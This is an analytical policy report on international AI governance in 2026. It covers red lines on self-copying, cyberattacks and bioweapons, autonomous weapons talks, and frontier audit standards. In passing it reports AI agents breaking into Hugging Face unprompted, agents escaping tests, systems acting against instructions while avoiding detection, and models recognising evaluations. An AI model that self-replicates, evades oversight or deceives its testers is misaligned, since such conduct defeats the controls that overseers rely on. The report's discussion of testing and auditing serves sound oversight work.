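The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. A new ban would add little unless it placed duties on AI companies. The United States largely lacks such duties. According to the news site Common Dreams, Congressman Greg Casar said in September 2026, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction."

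One useful rule would have firms that make DNA to order check what each customer is buying. In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed a letter asking Congress for such screening, Fortune (2026) reports. The London signatories want governments to make it compulsory and coordinate it across borders. Leaders of competing companies and scientists from competing countries have therefore asked for much the same thing, and screening doesn't require anyone to decide what an AI system can do.

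Most of the Beijing red lines limit AI systems. The line on power applies to a system's actions, but a model could cross the lines on copying and cyberattacks just by being capable of them, even if it never harmed anyone.

Abilities are hard to measure. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing may still be able to do it, because the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. Many dangerous abilities also have ordinary uses. To copy itself, an agent has to find files, rent a server and install software, which is work that customers pay agents to do. It may be impossible to remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one.

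A model's tendencies are even harder to test, because it may recognise the test. Nobody can fine or imprison a model, so a rule about its behaviour must also specify which person or company is responsible.

### Turning a slogan into a rule

A usable red line needs a definition, a test, a warning level below the line, someone to decide whether it has been crossed, and a consequence. "No AI system may copy itself without human approval" is a good slogan but includes none of these. The table gives a made-up example of all five.

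| Part | A possible rule on self-copying |
|---|---|
| Definition | A system starts a working copy of its own weights on a computer its operator did not assign to it, and no named person approved that copy. |
| Test | Testers put the system in a sealed network and record whether it can get hold of its weights, gain control of another server, and start a copy there. |
| Warning level | The system completes two of the three steps, even with hints. |
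| Who decides | The national safety institute, after independent experts have reviewed the evidence. |
| Consequence | If the system makes a copy in the test, the developer stops training and release until it has fixed the problem. If a copy escapes, the developer shuts the system down and searches for the copy, and its government warns others. |

Evaluators would disagree about almost every row, including what counts as a copy. An agent that starts ten more instances of the same model to split up its work has arguably copied itself ten times, although the weights never leave the developer's servers. The definition in the table excludes this, but a stricter evaluator might count it, and might also count a smaller model that the system has trained to imitate itself.

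"Approval" is no easier to define. Suppose a user tells an agent to do whatever it takes to keep a website running, and the agent copies itself to a spare server. Some evaluators would say the user approved this, and others would want explicit permission for the copy. The Beijing wording requires human assistance as well as approval, so a system that copied itself with permission but without help would still cross the line, whereas the Global Call requires only authorisation. Neither wording seems to cover a criminal who deliberately lets a stolen model spread, since a human has approved the copying.

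Evaluators would also disagree about how to test for self-replication, and a model could pass one test and fail another. Some would tell the model to copy itself to find out whether it can, while others would give it an unrelated task and watch whether it tries to copy itself.

The result also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in copying itself 2% of the time, a laboratory that gives it ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82) and may well report that the model cannot copy itself. A laboratory that gives it 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. The two laboratories could therefore test the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Even 100 failures in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 3%, which is not very reassuring if customers run the model millions of times.

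The warning level comes from the Venice statement. IDAIS proposes only limited testing for models below it. Above it, a developer would need a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Evaluators might disagree about whether to count a step that the model completed with hints. A cautious evaluator would count it, because the next model may not need any. The Shanghai laboratory has already tried a similar design. Concordia AI reports that the laboratory's framework has early-warning indicators and red lines for seven kinds of danger, including self-replication, and that the laboratory tested 18 models against them.

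Test results will often be unclear, so it matters who has the burden of proof. The Beijing statement places it on developers, who must show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Ten tests in which a system failed to copy itself would not be enough to show this, but they would probably let the developer go ahead if regulators had to prove the danger instead.

National institutes might also judge their own country's companies more leniently. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should work together on verification, but accepts that deciding where to set red lines and which test data to use will remain partly political.

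The Beijing signatories proposed that a country lose access to global markets if its rules failed an international audit. This might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the rest of the world shutting out the United States or China. Any penalty for models that anyone can download also has to come before release, because no one can recall them afterwards.

### How close are current models to the lines?

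Models have probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which covers any system able to carry out damaging attacks by itself. In April 2026 the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected people with very few resources to have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The signatories were scientists who wanted governments to act, but their judgement gained support in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The losses may not have been "serious", but the line is about ability, and it is difficult to argue that such systems lack it.

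On biological weapons, the answer depends on how much help counts as substantial. The London signatories report that in two years AI systems went from well below doctoral-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, though that is still far from a finished weapon. Some people may already be trying to build one with AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped suspicious attempts by its users, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

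The evidence on deception is worrying but harder to interpret. Bengio told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. That behaviour falls short of the Beijing red line, which covers only systems that can *consistently* mislead people about their own dangers. Tests for this ability are also unreliable, because a system that had fully crossed the line might well appear safe.

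There is less evidence on self-copying. The Global Call's organisers cite forecasts published by Google DeepMind in 2024 that AI might be able to copy itself and spread online as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw only early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control. The agents that escaped from tests that summer showed they could get into other people's computers, one of the three steps in the table. Getting hold of the weights should be harder if the developer guards them well, but the weights of an openly available model can simply be downloaded.

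The Beijing line on copying also forbids an AI system from creating a new one of similar or greater ability without human approval and help. Companies already use AI to build their next models, so whether they are near this line depends on how much of the work people still do. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), the Global Call's organisers and a partner group urged governments to limit this kind of self-improvement.

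### Objections

Critics can fairly complain that words such as "unduly" and "substantial" are vague. Courts interpret vague words in ordinary laws, but an AI agreement might have no court. The Global Call's organisers reply that experts in each field can work out the details. They point out that the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has begun listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The complaint seems right about "unduly" gaining power, which could describe a trading program that makes a lot of money. It is weaker for biological weapons, because governments have had a treaty on them since 1975.

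Red lines can also go out of date quickly. In 2024 the scientists wanted no AI to be capable of serious cyberattacks. Two years later many of the same people were recommending that trusted defenders get early access to such models, so that they could repair flaws before a wider release. That advice is sensible, but it means the original line did not hold. Bans on acts should last longer than bans on abilities. An attack on a hospital will still be wrong in ten years, when the skills behind it may be part of every programming tool.

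A strict biological line could stop useful research. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic had recently discovered a molecular machine that might lead to new gene therapies. A company that removed all advanced biology from its models would lose such discoveries. The London signatories would instead restrict the most dangerous abilities and data to vetted users until other defences improve. This seems reasonable for a few abilities, but scientists at little-known institutions would probably find it harder to get approval than those at famous ones.

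The hardest objection is that honest countries would keep the rules while others cheated. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing banned biological weapons, and that America must keep their researchers away from the most capable models. If so, those governments might sign a new ban and ignore it, as the Soviet Union ignored the ban on biological weapons.

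However, even a government with a secret weapons programme does not want terrorists to have one. It has its own reasons to make its companies' public models refuse to help them, and it loses little by doing so if a rival cheats. The same is partly true of self-copying, since a system that spreads without permission also endangers its owner. But many states want hacking tools for their spies and armed forces, so a country that gave them up would fall behind one that only pretended to. This is a good reason to start with biological weapons, as Amodei suggests.

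### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. The organisers had hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse initial red lines, that the UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on which lines were clear and verifiable, and that the Geneva dialogue would then produce a list. The summit's declaration was too general to endorse any, the panel avoided recommendations, and the Geneva dialogue seems not to have produced a list.

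The organisers wanted either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines or a joint statement by willing governments opening talks on a treaty by the end of the year, a much easier target than the Call suggests. Neither seems to have happened. The Call for Control came closest, but its 32 countries have agreed only to explore an institution and have not listed anything they would ban.

Political interest has grown, though. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed red lines in September. After a White House meeting that month, technology executives signed a "morally binding" agreement to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed France's Paris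 Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, a commitment that resembles the Global Call's line on systems that people cannot switch off. CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*), which is a reasonable worry given what became of the Seoul pledges.

Neither the United States nor China seems opposed to every red line. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would use AI to help uphold the ban on biological weapons, NTI reports. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes President Xi calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. But US official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should build up their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing good practice,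 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. The United States is therefore more likely to accept a ban that each country enforces at home than one enforced by an international regulator.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid global progress may become possible only in a crisis. The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this view. They prompted a series of appeals within weeks but were apparently not serious enough to produce a ban. António Guterres has set a one-year deadline for a common framework, ending in November 2027 (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but governments could meet it without prohibiting anything.

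## Are autonomous and nuclear weapons common ground?

The United States and China have found some common ground on nuclear weapons but very little on autonomous ones. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, the United States and Russia stopped a large majority of governments from opening negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The Global Call includes both subjects among its examples of possible red lines.

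The Bletchley and Seoul texts left military AI to other meetings. This probably made them easier to sign, because defence ministries had little reason to object. It also kept talks on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where Russia can block any decision.

### What is an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. For example, a drone might fly to a valley, search for tanks and attack the first one its software recognises. The user chose the valley and the type of target, but doesn't know which tank the drone will hit, or when. With a remotely piloted drone, a person picks each target.

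The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts uses a narrower definition. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a "lethal" autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target by itself. The experts later excluded cases where the person planning an attack chooses the specific target and timing, so a guided missile fired at a known bunker would not count. Some campaigners dislike the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warns that an agreement covering only some types of autonomous weapon would leave the others unregulated.

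Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", but governments have never agreed on what this means. It generally requires that the user understands how the weapon will behave, limits where, when and against what it operates, and can stop it if something goes wrong. An operator who has five seconds to approve each target a computer suggests is formally in control, but has no time to check whether the target is a tank or a tractor. Governments have preferred looser phrases. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ThePrint reports that a draft discussed in Geneva used "context appropriate human judgment and control".

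### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added one banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, the precedent campaigners would most like to repeat. The latest protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the "elements" of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

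Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. A panel at the RCRC Conference (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting, described growing support for this approach. The UN and the ICRC would ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Under the second tier, a navy could, for example, keep a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but with limits on when and where the crew may switch it on.

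The two-tier idea has practical advantages. Armies already have defensive systems that react faster than a person can, and few would give them up. But the first tier depends on a test that engineers would find hard to apply, because every weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported that day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that they might not reach agreement. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises the elements in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Armed forces should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust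 the machine too much, and people remain responsible for what the weapons do.

The elements contain neither of the bans the ICRC wanted. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. In August the ICRC (2026) had accepted that the draft elements fulfilled the group's task, but said any binding agreement would need several critical additions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

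The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Governments arrived with three rival proposals for what the expert group should do next.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
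| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador and a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A clear majority of states backed Schialer's compromise early in the week. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument at the midpoint of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding agreement. The number had grown quickly, though the counts do not measure quite the same thing. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than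 70 had said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Britain, which has led much of the work on frontier AI, did not back an Irish-led statement in October in which 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising The Guardian).

The United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It said governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia held that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids excessive harm to civilians.

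The American argument about civilians has some merit, since a weapon that reliably recognises a tank may be safer than an artillery shell. But a two-tier treaty would still allow such a weapon. The claim that existing law is enough is harder to accept, because that law assumes a commander can judge an attack in advance, which isn't possible if the commander can't predict what the weapon will hit.

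Russia objected on the first day to the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports, and blocked the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording of the mandate through the last two days:

- **Thursday evening:** Every operative part of Schialer's text was in square brackets, which mark disputed words. Delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
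- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft suggested negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- **Friday night:** The majority made one concession after another, and the protocol eventually became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
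- **By 3:30:** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended just before 5:00. Løvold reports talk in the corridors that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The Guardian also blamed Russia for the collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the United States had spent the week weakening the same text, so Russia probably saved Washington from having to reject it in public.

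### What the new mandate allows

Under the final document, the experts will draft an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". They will set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, consider whether governments need to develop that law further, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 and for ten more days in 2028, then report to that year's meeting of the parties.

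Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. Thöni said the coming work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report from Russian state media. This is the two-tier idea again, although Russia had just had that wording removed from the mandate.

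The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It called the result a missed opportunity but saw the size of the majority as a strong signal.

The Swiss are right that the mandate improves on the one from 2023. The experts can now write a whole agreement instead of a list of elements, and they have two years instead of three. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may also matter less than the drama suggests, because delegates who argue over a text line by line are negotiating even if the mandate uses another word. But the majority lost any commitment to a binding result. Even Schialer's version would have needed Russian and American consent at the end, so a better mandate might only have delayed the veto.

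The two countries had reason to fight so hard, even though a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. A ban that most of the world accepted would make autonomous weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies.

### Votes and summits elsewhere

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, which the United Nations published in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The resolution passed in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The 2024 resolution, which arranged consultations in New York, passed by 161 to 3, and the United States again voted for it and Russia against.

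The United States changed sides in 2025 and voted with Russia against that year's resolution, which passed by 156 to 5. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats the vote as evidence of broad political support. That seems right, but "an instrument" need not be binding. This may help explain why 163 states supported the resolution when only 98 were counted as favouring a binding agreement or being open to one.

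The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a wider subject, including AI that helps commanders make plans or sort intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed its call for responsible use, and the ICRC saw the event as a sign of interest in political action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

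None of the three texts is binding, so legal obligations cannot explain the loss of support. The later documents were more specific, which may have put off some governments, and American policy also changed between the second and third summits.

### China's unacceptable weapon

China's position sounds closer to the campaigners' than America's does. In 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In 2022 they proposed dividing such weapons into unacceptable ones, which governments should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate.

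China's 2022 working paper gives an unacceptable weapon five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns by itself and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper seems to require a weapon to meet all five tests, so the ban would cover almost nothing. A drone that hunts tanks autonomously but responds to a recall signal would fail the third test. Without the recall signal, it would still fail the fourth if it could tell a tank from a bus. Armies have little use for a weapon that attacks anything and that nobody can switch off, and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. China could therefore sign a binding ban on these terms without cancelling any useful programme.

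In its definition, China does accept that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, a principle the United States has resisted. The ban would be broad if China agreed that any one of the characteristics was enough to make a weapon illegal. China's abstentions at the UN suggest that it prefers to avoid committing itself while the United States and Russia take the blame for blocking a treaty.

### Why the nuclear statement was easier

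Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for caution in developing military AI generally.

Neither government gave up much by making this promise. American policy since 2022 had been to keep a human "in the loop" for these decisions, and Britain and France had made a similar commitment. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need for a system that launches them within minutes. Leaders also have a personal reason to agree, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would take away their power.

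Cheating would also bring little benefit. A country that secretly let software launch its nuclear missiles could launch somewhat faster, but it would run a large risk of destroying itself by accident. Countries have a stronger incentive to cheat on limits on autonomous drones. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot has an advantage. In the terms of the assurance game, most governments would rather keep humans in charge of nuclear launches whatever their rivals do, but an army that gives up autonomous drones may lose battles to one that keeps them.

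The negotiators also had a simpler task. Nuclear weapons were already well defined, only two leaders had to agree, and neither had to accept inspections. The CCW's delegates needed the consent of 128 governments and could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

But Biden and Xi left most of the difficult terms undefined. Human control of the "decision" does not rule out AI in the systems that detect an attack, choose targets or advise the president. If software reported that missiles would land in twelve minutes and recommended an immediate response, the president would still decide, but would have no independent way to check the warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that a computer's report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A modern officer might find it harder to doubt a system that had been right a thousand times. The statement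 also does not cover non-nuclear weapons aimed at an enemy's nuclear forces.

The statement's present standing is uncertain because it was a political commitment, not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. The US Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act in December 2024, which gives the American commitment some basis in domestic law. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, but the AI passages in the September 2026 summit texts and the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain no renewal of it. Trump and Xi could jointly reaffirm it with little effort, and could extend it to early-warning systems. Russia has not made a matching promise in public, so a statement by all five permanent members of the Security Council would be more valuable.

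### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to look beyond the CCW. They have done so before. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only modest limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation. Norway did the same for cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) in 2007, and governments adopted that ban in 2008. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 member states, according to its *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026).

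The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The bans still led members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines and almost ended the legal trade in them. Even the United States largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty hope for the same effect, and the 98 states would be a good start.

The precedent has weakened since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Several European countries bordering Russia have since left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has left the one on cluster munitions. These governments had once accepted the humanitarian case but changed their minds when they felt threatened.

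Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. Mines were an old technology that many generals thought they could do without, whereas armies expect to depend more on autonomy each year. Mines are easy to recognise, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software, so a treaty member could violate a ban with an update.

Japan makes the best case for staying in the CCW. In 2024 its government argued that rules work only if the countries with advanced technology take part, and asked for "effective" rules instead of binding ones. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but not its neighbours. This is a strong argument for a country in Japan's position, but staying in the CCW lets the least willing government block rules for everyone else. A separate treaty seems more useful for the many states that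 will buy autonomous weapons rather than develop them, especially if it focuses on weapons that target people.

Governments could start separate treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons without leaving the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's parties kept discussing cluster munitions until 2011, three years after the separate treaty banning them, but never agreed on a protocol.

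## Could countries share standards for auditing AI models?

Countries that trust each other could probably accept one another's test results for AI models, but the standards they would need hardly exist yet. Auditors can already certify how a company manages its AI work, but most of the documents that deal with frontier risks are too vague to audit against. Governments could accept audit standards more easily than a weapons ban, because they wouldn't have to give up anything their armies want. In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised to work on a common framework, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

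### What an auditor examines

An auditor of a frontier developer looks at the model, the safeguards and the company's management. The safeguards include the filters that block dangerous requests and the security around the model's weights. When looking at management, the auditor asks who can stop a release and whether the company followed its own rules last time.

An auditor who checks only one of these may assess it correctly and still misjudge the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. A company's best-known product may be well protected while its staff use a riskier internal model. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. It may also guard its public service carefully but store the weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products would have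 missed the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because those models were unreleased.

The paper also recommends that auditors check how a company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could point to a secret training run. Some of its many authors work for AI testing organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would gain from more auditing. But the paper does not overstate what each kind of audit can prove.

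### What each level of access can show

Most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary customer has. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit that go beyond this, though their estimates of what these audits would cost are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and cost | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
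| Public use | The released product | Varies | The product did something dangerous when we tried it | Anything the company has not released |
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | We found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; documents that don't match practice |
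| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above the agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
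| 4. Very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying, even if we assume it wants to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Showing that a model is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. A member of the public could prove that a model can hack by using it to produce one working cyberattack. To show that a model can't hack, an auditor has to rule out poor prompting, hidden versions and deliberate concealment as reasons it failed, which is why the higher levels need so much access.

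Brundage and colleagues recommend level-one audits for all frontier AI and, in the near term, level-two audits for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level-one audits. In January 2026 they thought level three might become possible in early 2027 and level four in late 2027, if investment began soon. Even the most expensive audits would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

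### The standards that already exist

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation must write a policy, assess risks, name the people responsible and keep records. An independent certifier can check that it meets these requirements, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard sets no limits on a model's capabilities. In principle, a company could keep its certificate while releasing a model that could provide dangerous information about chemistry, if it had assessed the risk and documented its decision.

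The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for technical standards to support the AI Act. These mostly concern high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, and the bodies missed their first deadline in 2025. For frontier models, the EU relies on its code of practice, which requires companies to bring in independent evaluators. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

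In the United States, NIST's general framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. NIST has also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models for weapons and cyberattacks. An auditor could use the draft as a checklist but couldn't use it to fail a model, because it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, is more exact. It grew out of a 2024 document that required a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of the test questions, of which there had to be at least 1,000. Auditors need pass marks like this, but the questions mainly cover political content, discrimination and people's legal rights. A separate Chinese framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and weapons but sets no pass marks.

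| Document | Covers frontier risks? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, management processes | Yes, if the company wants a certificate |
| European standards for the AI Act | Mostly not | For some products |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| NIST general framework | Only in general terms; mainly management | No |
| NIST draft on misuse | Yes | No |
| Chinese generative AI standard | Mostly not | Optional; a provider can test itself |
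| Chinese safety framework | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Illinois law | Yes, through the company's own safety framework | Yes, every year from 2028 |

### The Illinois audit rule

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state House passed the bill 110 to 0, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit rule applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

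The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has done so. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary", but the company may require documents to be read on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls.

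*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts SB 315 with the rules in California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally rely on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results. A company that ignores its own framework will find it harder to hide this under SB 315.

As in California, though, each company chooses its own thresholds, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier safety, so the first auditors may write them during their audits. The company publishes the report with redactions and sends the state the same redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

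### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the broadest recent attempt to bring governments and companies together on common evaluation. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
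- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Stanciuc instead lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has the same text under another name.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and build on the work of the Network. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

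They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", subject to independent evaluation. The word "recognized" is useful because it would let a government adopt another country's standard instead of writing its own. They saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, but went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

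Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from openly available models. Governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report systemic risks, and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

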